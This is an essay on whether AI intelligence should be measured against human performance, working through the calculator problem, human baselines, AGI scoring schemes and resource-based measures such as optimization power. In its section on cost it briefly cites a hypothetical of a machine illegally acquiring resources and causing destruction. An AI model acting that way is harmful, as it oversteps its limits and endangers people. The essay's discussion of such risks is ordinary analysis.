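# Should Intelligence Be Measured Against Human Performance? The Calculator Problem and Resource-Based Measures

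## Why a calculator makes the question hard

People who build and test AI usually judge a machine by comparing it with humans, such as by whether it can beat a grandmaster at chess or pass an exam that many candidates fail. This comparison is convenient, but it gives odd results for very simple machines. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone alive, yet hardly anyone thinks it is intelligent. Some researchers respond by keeping humans as the standard and widening the range of tasks. Others want a measure that leaves humans out, and some want it to include the time, energy, money or experience used to get a result.

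### Sixteen digits against the clock

World Mental Calculation's *Memoriad 2024* (2024) gives 84,736,251 × 43,214,321 as a sample task in its account of an international contest. The answer is 3,661,819,551,050,571. The school method, as Scientific American describes it, multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, which here means 64 small products and then a long addition. Competitors do all of it in their heads and write down only the answer.

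Aaryan Shukla of India holds the official record for mentally multiplying 8-digit numbers. According to Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 8-digit numbers (set of 10)*, Shukla finished ten products in 2 minutes 35.41 seconds in Dubai on 6 December 2024, or about 15.5 seconds each. Another list, *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records*, gives a time ten seconds shorter for the same feat. It includes records up to April 2026 and shows nobody beating Shukla since. Under that list's rules, one wrong answer invalidates the attempt, and the clock runs until the competitor has finished writing.

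The Hewlett-Packard 9100A, a desktop calculator from the late 1960s, took at most 22 milliseconds to multiply, according to specifications reproduced by the HP Memory Project. That is about 700 times as fast as Shukla's 15.541 seconds. A cheap pocket calculator may be slower than the 9100A, but even at a tenth of a second per product it would be 150 times as fast as Shukla. Programmable models that multiply in under a millisecond are more than 15,000 times as fast. Any of these ratios is large enough for the argument below.

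But the race is less one-sided than the ratio suggests. *The 'Powerful Pocketful'* (Whitney, Rodé and Tung, 1972) introduced the HP-35, a scientific calculator that fits in a shirt pocket and shows ten significant digits. Given the product above, it would display 3.661819551 × 10¹⁵ and lose the last six digits. A user who wanted all sixteen would have to split each number in half, do four smaller multiplications and add up the pieces. The circuits could still do this easily, but the user would now have to type 32 digits. At two keys a second, the typing alone would take 16 seconds, and Shukla would have finished by then.

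So the calculator's lead depends on when timing starts and whose time is counted. The human's time similarly depends on whether practice is included. Khaleej Times' *Dubai* (2025) reports that Shukla, then 14, had trained since the age of six and practised two to three hours a day. If Shukla kept to that routine throughout, the 15.5-second result took roughly six to nine thousand hours of preparation.

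### The argument, and four ways out of it

The trouble that calculators make for the human comparison fits in four lines:

1. A system is intelligent to the degree that it outperforms people at tasks that cost people mental effort.
2. Multiplying eight-digit numbers costs people mental effort, and a calculator far outperforms everyone at it.
3. So a calculator is highly intelligent.
4. But a calculator is not highly intelligent.

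The conclusion follows from the two premises and contradicts the last line, so either a premise or the last line must be false. The premise about multiplication seems true, since the task takes nearly everyone a great deal of effort, even if the very best people need little (Shukla told Guinness World Records that "it's so fast that you can't think"). The error is therefore probably in the definition in the first line or the verdict in the last.

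Few researchers would defend the definition as it stands. It is closer to what the phrase "smarter than humans" suggests when no task is specified. Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* collected reactions to that phrase after Elon Musk used it in a forecast. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, summed up the calculator problem by saying that a calculator is "much 'smarter' than humans" at arithmetic but much less capable at higher mathematics.

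The obvious fix is to require an intelligent system to do well at many kinds of task. A calculator fails almost all of them and cannot even read a sum written out in words. Views that take human performance as the standard usually require this breadth, and so does a more mathematical proposal that makes no reference to humans and averages a system's success over an enormous range of environments. An environment here is the situation a system acts in, which gives it observations and rewards. Both approaches then need an explanation of which tasks belong in the range and how much weight each one gets.

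Another repair is to define intelligence as results per unit of resources. One version divides optimization power, roughly how improbably good an outcome the system reached, by the resources used to reach it. At first this seems to make the problem worse, because the calculator uses a fraction of a second and very little battery power, while Shukla needs 15 seconds and a childhood of practice. A defender of this view therefore has to add something, perhaps by counting the work of the engineers who found the method and built it into the calculator, or by again considering the breadth of tasks a system can do.

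A definition of intelligence can also require learning. According to Whitney and colleagues, the HP-35 kept its mathematical routines in read-only memory, as 768 instructions. Use doesn't change them, so the calculator does its millionth multiplication exactly as it did its first, whereas Shukla got faster with practice. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave a strict version of the requirement when he told Axios that a machine smarter than a person would have to be better at "completely new problems", and that problems roughly like ones people had already solved for it would not count. Two views build on this idea. One treats intelligence as adaptation by a system that has too little knowledge and time, and the other as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into skill, with people as the point of comparison.

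Another option is to give up the single scale and treat general intelligence as a profile of abilities without a total score. This easily accommodates the calculator. On this view, it is superb at arithmetic and useless at everything else, and there is no further fact about how intelligent it is overall. Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, similarly told Axios that an AI system is "just one dot in this high-dimensional space of intelligence" and that it is silly to ask whether it is smarter or dumber than another dot. But profiles can rank two systems overall only when one is at least as good as the other at everything.

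Nothing stops anyone from combining these repairs, and most serious proposals do.

### When "computer" was a job

Comparing a calculating machine with a person was once a practical question about staffing. Before electronic computers, a computer was someone who did calculations for a living. Turing (1950) still used the word this way in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, where he described a human computer as a person who follows fixed rules and argued that a machine could follow the same rules.

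Three years earlier, in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Turing (1947) told the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE, a machine that Britain's National Physical Laboratory was planning to build. As a working rule, he said, it could do any job that a human computer could do "in one ten-thousandth of the time", unless the job was too trivial to be worth giving it. The estimate held up fairly well. The Pilot Model ACE, which the laboratory later built, could multiply in 3 milliseconds, about 5,000 times as fast as Shukla's average, although the two tasks are not quite the same.

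Turing made little of the machine's speed, and was already discussing breadth and learning before anyone had a working machine to apply them to. In the lecture, speed mattered mainly because nobody would have paid for the machine without it. Turing thought mathematicians should be interested in the digital machine's ability to tackle almost any computing problem, since the analogue machines of the day each handled a limited range. The lecture was, as far as anyone knows, the first public one to mention machine intelligence, and in it Turing asked for "a machine that can learn from experience". In a letter to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby from about the same period, Turing conceded that the ACE in its ordinary, disciplined use would be "entirely uncritical when anything goes wrong".

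### A standard that moves

After machines took over the human computers' work, people stopped seeing skill at long multiplication as a sign of intelligence in a machine. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that whenever a machine masters a task thought to require "real intelligence", people reclassify the task as merely mechanical so that humans stay special. Chess was treated as a measure of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and it mattered much less afterward. In the Turing test, which Turing called the imitation game, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed it decisively in 2025 and received little news coverage for it.

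If Hofstadter is right, the last line of the calculator argument is suspect. Perhaps people deny that calculators are intelligent only because calculators can do arithmetic. By that reasoning no machine could ever qualify as intelligent, because people would stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine could do it.

A kinder reading is that people learned something about the tasks. A person who can multiply eight-digit numbers can nearly always do much else, such as read the rules of the contest, notice a misprint, or explain the method to a beginner. Multiplication was therefore decent evidence of those other abilities. A calculator can multiply but lacks the rest, so multiplication is no longer good evidence of them in machines, and people are right to stop using it that way. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, describes a similar case from the wartime codebreaking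 machines. Turing designed a device that weighed unreliable clues by a kind of majority vote, a modest task that we might credit to intelligence in a person. Copeland calls it suggestive that a machine could do it. It could suggest that the device had some intelligence or that the task never needed any, and we can't tell which from the device alone.

Asking what the machine still lacks is one way to tell a good revision of the standard from a defensive one. Someone who gives arithmetic less weight can name many abilities that accompany it in people and that a calculator lacks. Someone who gives an exam less weight after a machine has passed it should also be able to name what the machine lacks, which gets harder as systems become broader. A writer in Scientific American describes a friend's thought experiment that illustrates this. The friend argued that if people in 1995 were shown today's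 AI systems, most would call the intelligence humanlike, perhaps superhuman. The experiment would not work with calculators, which people in 1995 already had.

### The terms, and three different questions

A *human-relative measure* scores a system by comparing it with what people achieve on the same tasks, as in "seven hundred times as fast as the record holder". An *absolute measure*, such as "22 milliseconds per product", has a definition and units that don't refer to human performance. The difference matters because human performance changes. *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records* gives the record in 2006 for ten eight-digit products as 13 minutes, about five times Shukla's total. A calculator made in 2006 has therefore lost four fifths of its advantage over the record holder, although its circuits have not changed.

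A human-relative measure needs a *human baseline*, which is the recorded performance of a stated group of people under stated conditions. The calculator's lead over "human performance" depends on both the group and the conditions. At Memoriad 2024, World Mental Calculation reports, 57 people entered the multiplication event, and the winner, Shashank Jain, averaged just under 22 seconds a product with no mistakes. Pawar Riddhi Ganesh finished the set faster, in 185 seconds, but made an error. Competitors in such events also tend to be slower than people attempting records, because they have to be so careful. Most adults would need pencil and paper.

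A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers can give to many systems. A contest to calculate ten products without errors in the shortest time is a small benchmark. A *resource* is anything limited that a system uses to get a result, such as time, computation, memory, energy, money or experience. A *narrow system* performs well on one task or a small fixed set of tasks. *General intelligence* is the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, though people dispute how wide the range must be and who gets to decide. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a machine with that ability. Definitions of AGI usually refer to humans. For example, the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted by Scientific American.

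Much of the disagreement over calculators comes from confusing three questions. The first is what intelligence is. This is a question about a concept, and the common judgment about whether calculators are intelligent is one piece of evidence for answering it. The second is how to measure intelligence. Two people can agree on a definition and have no practical way to apply it, and a stopwatch can measure something exactly that neither of them would call intelligence. The third is what people need to know about machines, such as which jobs a system can take over, what it costs to run, and what damage it could do. Some evaluators report a time horizon, which is the length of task a system is likely to complete, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. They mostly want to answer the third question, and they can do so without deciding whether the system is intelligent.

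A contract can involve all three. Scientific American reports that under the agreement Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology last until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and a panel of experts must verify the declaration. The panel would have to settle on a concept and find a way to measure it, while the two companies mostly want to know who may sell what. In 1947, the head of a computing office deciding whether to order an ACE needed little more than Turing's ratio and the machine's price, and did not need to know whether it could think.

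## Human performance as the standard

The main reason to keep people as the standard is that humans are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts. People disagree about crows and chess programs, but not about someone who can hold down a job, follow a quarrel and learn a new card game. Anyone deciding what to test in a machine can therefore start with human abilities and the tests psychologists have refined for more than a century.

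Human scores also make raw numbers easier to interpret. A score of 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, could mean that a model is very good or that the questions are easy. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists average about 70%, which suggests that the model is very good. The paper compares human-based scales with horsepower, a unit that James Watt tied to something familiar so that people could compare very different machines. Measuring a model on a human-based scale similarly doesn't imply that it is like a human.

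Many questions about AI are already comparisons with people. An employer wants to know whether a system can do a job that a person does now. A regulator deciding whether to allow self-driving cars wants to know whether they crash more often than human drivers. Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done, and will probably start with the same standard when a machine makes the mistake. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, adds a reason for drawing the line at the human level. A system with narrower abilities than a person's is a tool that makes its users more productive. One that could do almost everything people do would be more like a new supply of workers, and could lead to explosive economic growth or to people losing control. Todd concedes that breadth and skill both come in degrees, so any exact line is arbitrary.

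### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this view. It defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different mental tests and applying factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with a few broad abilities that each contain many narrow ones. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory.

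Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about buying pens | 4 | 10 |
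| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip from a list of direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
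| Speed | Work out 9 × 10 × 11 quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A total score of 100 means AGI. Both models scored zero for memory storage because neither kept what it learned from one session to the next. Physical skills such as balance and touch don't count, because the authors wanted to measure only the mind.

The score of 57 is now old, but in August 2026 the web page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, running as an agent, would do better, mostly on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100 on every ability. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

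The pass marks don't follow human performance as closely as the definition suggests. To earn full credit for transcribing clear speech, a model must get fewer than 5.83% of words wrong, which is the human error rate on the same recordings. But the pass mark on SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, is 80%, and Khoja and Hiscott report that people average 88.9% on a subset of it. A model could apparently meet that mark while doing worse than the average person. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat such tests as necessary but not sufficient for a pass, so a grader still has to judge whether the model really has the ability. They accept that two graders might come up with different totals.

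### What a calculator would score

A fair score for the HP-35 pocket calculator would be about 1 point out of 100. Speed consists of ten skills worth one point each, and a system earns the point for a skill if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. One of these skills is doing basic arithmetic quickly and accurately, with calculations such as 72 ÷ 2. The calculator earns that point if a grader types in the calculations. Mathematics has two more points for arithmetic, but these also cover word problems, which the calculator can't read. A grader could read the problems, choose the operations and press the keys, and then award the calculator 3 points, but the grader would be doing most of the thinking.

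The list of required abilities does most of the work here, since the calculator gets nothing for eight of the ten abilities and almost nothing for the other two. But a list would not be enough without a cap on each ability. Suppose a system's score were simply the average, over ten abilities, of its performance divided by a person's. A person would score 1. A machine that was 700 times as good as a person at one ability and useless at the other nine would score 700 ÷ 10 = 70, and so would count as seventy times as intelligent as a person. If mᵢ is the machine's performance on ability i and hᵢ is the human's, the capped version is

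score = (1/10) × Σ min(1, mᵢ/hᵢ)

and the same machine now scores 0.1, however fast it gets. Hendrycks and colleagues award points in steps instead of using ratios, but their cap has the same effect. A calculator that just beats the average adult gets one point for arithmetic speed, and so does one that is a billion times as fast.

The cap stops a system from getting extra credit for being superhuman, but below the cap a strength can still make up for a weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that human abilities depend on one another, so a person with an extreme deficit in one usually has serious trouble functioning. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They give the example of a system that scores 90 overall but zero on memory storage, which would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. Khoja and Hiscott go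 further and suggest that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest ability. Taken literally, that would give GPT-5 a score of zero, the same as the calculator. The problem disappears at 100, which requires full marks for every ability. The objection therefore doesn't affect the definition of AGI, but it makes a score like 57 hard to interpret.

### Percentiles and the survey wording

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, sets out a scheme with a different set of ten parts. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

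Evaluators would give a system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, and keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, the system's result is the percentage of the sample that it outperforms. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world work. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties can match almost anyone in the sample at everything. Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks before drawing conclusions from that result, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

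A percentile also caps the score. A machine slightly faster than everyone in the sample and one a million times as fast both outperform 100% of the sample. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They still want evaluators to measure it, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is far more useful than one that takes six hours.

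So far the framework is a plan with no results. The profiles Burnell and colleagues show are of imaginary systems, and they say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. DeepMind launched a public contest to build the missing evaluations when it announced the framework in Burnell and Kelly (2026), *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

Surveys of AI researchers have used a much shorter definition. In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, "high-level machine intelligence" exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (AI Impacts, 2014, updated 2022). The surveys asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, even if nobody had adopted them for it. "Every task" rules out the calculator. Taken literally,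 the definition may also rule out every other machine, because a careful person never loses at noughts and crosses and no machine can do better than that. "Better" should presumably be read as "at least as well".

### Far beyond human on arrival

Katja Grace, who worked on AI Impacts, raised two problems with the phrase "human-level AI" years before any of these scores existed. The first, in Grace (2015), *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, is that a machine's skills develop at different rates, so by the time its slowest skill reaches the human level, the others will have had years to pass it. Grace gave the example of arithmetic, at which a "human-level" machine built in 2015 would already have been far better than people. The phrase suggests a machine roughly equal to people, but such a machine would be what most people think of as extremely superhuman.

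It is easier to see what Grace means with a finer set of terms, which some writers on AI risk use for a machine's ability within a single domain:

| Term | How the machine compares with people | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | It can do nothing that they can't | Chess programs against masters, 1966 |
| Infrahuman | It is clearly weaker but finds the odd surprising move | Chess programs against masters, 1986 |
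| Par-human | It wins some and loses some | A home computer against a strong amateur at chess, 1991 |
| High-human | It is as good as exceptional people | Chess programs just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | It always wins | Chess programs, 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its results | Chess programs, around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | It is far ahead, in a domain with a lot of room above people | Arithmetic, when speed counts |
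| Optimal | Nothing could do better | Draughts programs, 2007 |

The order of these categories is not fixed. Most people can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so optimal play in that game is not superhuman. A Go program could be strongly superhuman but not efficient, if it occasionally made a mistake that a human master would spot. The calculator is strongly superhuman at arithmetic when speed matters. When only the right answer matters, it is optimal for any product that fits on its display, but so is a patient person with a pencil. The calculator is strictly infrahuman at nearly everything else.

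In these terms, Grace's point is that a machine at least par-human in every domain will be superhuman or better in many of them. GPT-5 already surpasses humans in some ways without having reached par in every domain. Khoja and Hiscott write that it has far more knowledge than any human and is much faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics, yet its total was 57.

Defenders of the human standard reply that they meant it as a minimum. Hendrycks and colleagues say "match or exceed", so a machine that scores 100 can be far above the human level. Khoja and Hiscott accordingly tell readers who want to know how close AGI is to look at where models fall short and ignore where they excel. This seems right for finding out whether a system has any gaps left. It is much less useful for finding out what the system could do to the world, because a system barely better than a graduate and one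 better than every living scientist can both score 100.

AI Impacts also argues that the effects people expect from human-level AI may arrive before any machine meets the standard. For example, a system with poor hearing and no sense of rhythm could still automate most of AI research. AI Impacts considers relaxing the standard to "competitive with a human", so that strengths could make up for missing skills, but finds this hard to define usefully. A company may already be willing to pay more for a microscope than for an employee, so a standard based on willingness to pay could count the microscope as human-level.

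Hendrycks and colleagues deal with timing by naming the dangerous abilities separately from AGI. These include "cyberwarfare AI", which could run sophisticated attacks on power grids or financial systems, and "recursive AI", which could do all AI research without human help. They say some could come before AGI and others after it. This solution is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that reaching the human level is the event to watch for.

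### At any cost, or at human cost

Grace also objects that "human-level" can refer to a machine that matches human thinking at any cost, or to one that does so for what a human costs. The expensive version could plausibly exist years before the cheap one, but people often imagine both arriving together because they haven't distinguished them. AI Impacts asks whether a machine that reproduces human behavior for ten billion dollars a year should count as human-level, even though it would not take anyone's job at that price.

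According to AI Impacts, each version matters for different questions. If the worry is how people will react to such a machine, or whether it might acquire resources illegally and cause destruction, its existence matters more than its running cost. For questions about jobs or economic growth, the cost is crucial.

The definitions above treat cost differently. The survey wording requires machines to do every task "more cheaply". Hendrycks and colleagues leave cost out and limit only time, in the part of the test about speed. They use a separate term, "replacement AI", for machines that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people. They also point out that economic value is a poor sign of general intelligence, because the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Burnell and colleagues would measure response time separately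 and also leave cost out.

A defender can therefore answer Grace by stating which version they mean. But a score of 57 or 100 doesn't reflect running cost, which can differ by a factor of a thousand between two systems with the same score. Anyone concerned about jobs needs to know the cost as well as the score. The distinction has never mattered much for the calculator, because it is both better and cheaper than a human computer at the one thing it does.

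### Which human?

A calculator beats any human baseline at arithmetic and falls below any human baseline at nearly everything else, so the choice of baseline doesn't change how it compares. For AI systems that perform better than some humans and worse than others, that choice can decide whether they count as AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the well-educated adult as their standard, and Burnell and colleagues chose a broad sample of adults who finished secondary school. An earlier Google DeepMind paper, from 2023, used skilled adults. METR's *AGI*, a short guide to definitions from an organisation that tests AI models, describes that paper's five levels, which run from "emerging", on a par with unskilled people, to "superhuman", better than every skilled person. In between, Todd explains, a "competent" AGI has to match the median skilled person and an "expert" one the 90th percentile.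 The survey wording is harder still to meet, because employers hire specialists such as surgeons and translators, and a machine that beats human workers at every task has to beat all of them at their own work.

*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* objects to standards that require a machine to do anything that any human can do. Such a machine would need Einstein's ability in physics and a comparable genius's ability in every other field. No person has ever met that standard, even though people are the reason anyone believes in general intelligence. The essay argues that the standard also does practical harm, because people hear that AI is far from the "human level" when it is only far from a level that no human has reached. It proposes keeping "AGI" for systems at about the average person's level and using "superintelligence" for those that match the best.

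Some readers took the opposite view in the comments. One argued that everything interesting humanity does is the work of people with abilities most humans lack, and that the warnings about AGI were always about machines with those abilities. Todd similarly argues that beating randomly chosen people isn't very interesting, since nobody hires at random for most jobs.

Both sides have a point, and they are mostly answering different questions. It makes little sense to judge whether a system has general intelligence at all by a standard that ordinary people fail, but the average adult is irrelevant to whether a system can replace a surgeon. Hendrycks and colleagues address the first question, and they explicitly reject a "superhuman aggregate" of everything that educated people know between them. Their standard is still demanding. They describe a score of 100 as the level of someone who has mastered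 every part of the test, and the parts include calculus, musical judgment and telling a Siberian husky from other dogs, so plenty of graduates would lose points.

Another commenter on the essay suggested, as a compromise, comparing a machine with the median person after a month of training on the task. Most people don't know the rules of chess, but they could learn to play passably in a month, and it seems fair to expect the same of an AGI. The essay's author thought a version of this was sensible, as long as the machine got the training too. The length of the training would then matter a great deal, since Shukla was probably far less skilled after one month of practice than after eight years.

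The "human level" also depends on which tools the testers allow. A reader of Todd's essay objected that an expert is far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and better again with mathematical software, so the level can move by orders of magnitude. Burnell and colleagues face a similar difficulty with machines. They want to test whole systems, including built-in tools, but admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They propose giving the people in the human baseline the same tools. This makes the comparison fair, but if both sides have a calculator, the test no longer measures how well either can do arithmetic.

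The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares machines with the combined intellectual capability of humanity as well as with individuals, as Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) note in *Unsocial Intelligence*. They argue that choosing between such standards can't be purely technical, because it always involves a judgment about what is worth building and for whom.

Romero and colleagues would avoid picking a group by using the whole population of the world. They rate each test question on 18 scales of ability and knowledge. A question's difficulty depends on p, the share of all living people who would get it right:

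L = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one person in a thousand can answer is at level 3. A claim that a system has reached level 3 in reasoning then has a definite meaning that doesn't depend on which students took a particular exam. Because nobody can test the whole world, Romero and colleagues start with results from international school exams and similar sources, and ask a language model to estimate how everyone else would do. When they used parts of a sample to predict the results of the full sample, their best method had low errors. The extrapolation to the whole world is harder to check, and relying on a language model for the human baseline is a little awkward when the purpose is to measure language models.

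The formula also implies an upper limit for any scale of this kind. About eight billion people are alive, so a question that exactly one of them can answer is at level 9.9. If nobody can answer it, p is zero and the level is undefined. A human-relative measure can therefore show that a machine has surpassed every human, but not by how much.

### How good the human scores are

Once researchers have chosen a group of people, they often test them carelessly. In 2025, Wei and colleagues reviewed how AI evaluators collect human baselines. Romero and colleagues summarise the common faults in that review as small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, different sets of questions for people and models, and failure to report how uncertain the results were.

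In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much test conditions can matter. They first reviewed 101 reports introducing benchmarks for answering questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and about 28 more gave a human score but not the number of people tested. Only one mentioned a time limit for human participants.

They then ran their own experiment, in which 153 people answered 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks. In one condition, participants saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterward. In another, they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. Two further conditions mixed these features. Accuracy in the online study was 66.9% after a glimpse and 81.0% with the question first and no time limit, and on one benchmark the gap reached 24 points. Of the 20 models Kang and colleagues tested on the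 same questions, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, but just 6 beat those who read the question first and had no time limit.

Published human scores can be even further off. For V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%, but participants in the experiment reached at most 60.6%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Kang and colleagues used a sample of the questions and reduced the answers to two options. Their participants also couldn't zoom in, so some of the details may have been too small to see. Still, a model scoring 80% would appear well below people by the first figure and well above them by the second.

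Defenders of the human standard can fairly reply that these are faults in how people have used it, and that they know how to fix them. Kang and colleagues say that missing details don't prove the original studies were bad. They recommend showing people the question first, giving people and models identical items, and reporting the viewing conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, includes similar rules. Developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and what resources they could use, or explain why there is no human baseline.

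Following these rules makes a claim more believable but much narrower. For example, "better than humans at understanding images" becomes "more accurate than a hundred people recruited online, who read the question first and could not zoom in". An employer can use the narrower claim if the job resembles the test, but drawing conclusions about general intelligence requires a great many such claims.

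## Results for the resources spent

Some researchers think people are the wrong standard altogether. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its risks, made the case in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) with an imaginary "Fly-Q" test that scores flying machines against the average pigeon. Such a test might rank pigeons well, but it would not have helped the Wright brothers, who needed to calculate lift. Yudkowsky wanted an equivalent of lift for intelligence, a quantity that applies to any system and accounts for the resources it uses. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning that an intelligent system reaches unusually good outcomes in many kinds of situation while using few resources.

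### Measuring the result in bits

Optimization here means bringing about outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. To measure it, Yudkowsky counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system reached, and compares that number with the number of all possible outcomes. The smaller the fraction, the less likely anyone would be to do so well by luck. These fractions quickly become tiny (nobody will ever get a play as good as Shakespeare's by shuffling the letters of a book), so he takes a logarithm:

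optimization power = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

The result is measured in bits. If a system gets the second-best of eight outcomes, two of the eight are at least that good, and it scores log₂(8 ÷ 2) = 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3. Each extra bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good, so 20 bits is roughly a one-in-a-million result. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of attempts to make the idea precise, uses a slightly more general version for cases where some outcomes are likelier than others. It replaces the fraction with the probability of doing at least this well if the system had not acted.

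This measure is absolute because its formula doesn't refer to people. Suppose the answer sheet in a multiplication contest has 16 boxes for the digits of the product. There are 10¹⁶ ways to fill the boxes and only one is right, so a correct answer is worth log₂(10¹⁶), or about 53 bits. Shukla and a calculator with a 16-digit display both score 53 bits for each product, because they reach the same outcome and the formula depends only on the outcome.

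The formula requires an order of preference among the possible answers, and the choice of order can change the score a lot. For the sample problem from Memoriad, the ten-digit HP-35 would display an answer that is 50,571 too low. If closer answers are better, about 101,000 of the possible answers are at least as good as that one, and the HP-35 scores 36.5 bits. If the judges accept only the exact product, all wrong answers are equally bad, so every possible answer is at least as good as the HP-35's, and it scores zero.

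The measurer also chooses how many outcomes count as possible. An answer sheet with 20 boxes would raise the score for the same product to 66 bits, although the calculation is no harder. Both numbers in the sample problem end in 1, so the product must too, and counting only answers that end in 1 gives a score of 50 bits. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right starting distribution is "the entire problem, basically", because doing so is close to already knowing which tasks are hard.

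Another reader gave Yudkowsky a sharper version of this difficulty, using two tasks that each require printing ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Many more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though writing a good song is harder than printing ten million zeros, which takes only a few lines of code.

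Yudkowsky replied that printing the zeros looks easy because people immediately think of a short program that does it. A system that could only try random strings and check each one would have more trouble with the zeros than with the song. This is true, and the formula uses random trial as its baseline. But bits then measure how improbable a result is, which can be very different from how hard it is to get. Dividing by effort makes this mismatch worse, because the program that prints zeros produces an enormous number of bits with almost no effort.

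### Bits per second

Yudkowsky suggested dividing a system's optimization power by the resources it used. He got the idea after hearing a senior AI researcher propose measuring an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory input. The proposal reminded him of *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), in which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected to measuring programmers' productivity by lines of code written per month, because this encourages them to write bad, long-winded code. Dijkstra thought managers should treat the lines as "lines spent", and that they were entering them "on the wrong side of the ledger". If two programs do the same job, the shorter one is usually better. Yudkowsky similarly treats memory and processing power as resources spent.

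Other definitions include the same idea without measuring anything in bits. Yudkowsky quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who defines intelligence as "the ability to optimally use limited resources—including time—to achieve goals". The AI pioneers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum said an intelligent system must quickly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense space of possibilities.

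In the multiplication example, with time as the resource, Shukla gets 53 bits in 15.5 seconds, or 3.4 bits per second. A calculator that takes a tenth of a second gets about 530 bits per second, which is 155 times as many. Because both get the same number of bits, this is just the ratio of their speeds, which a stopwatch would also give.

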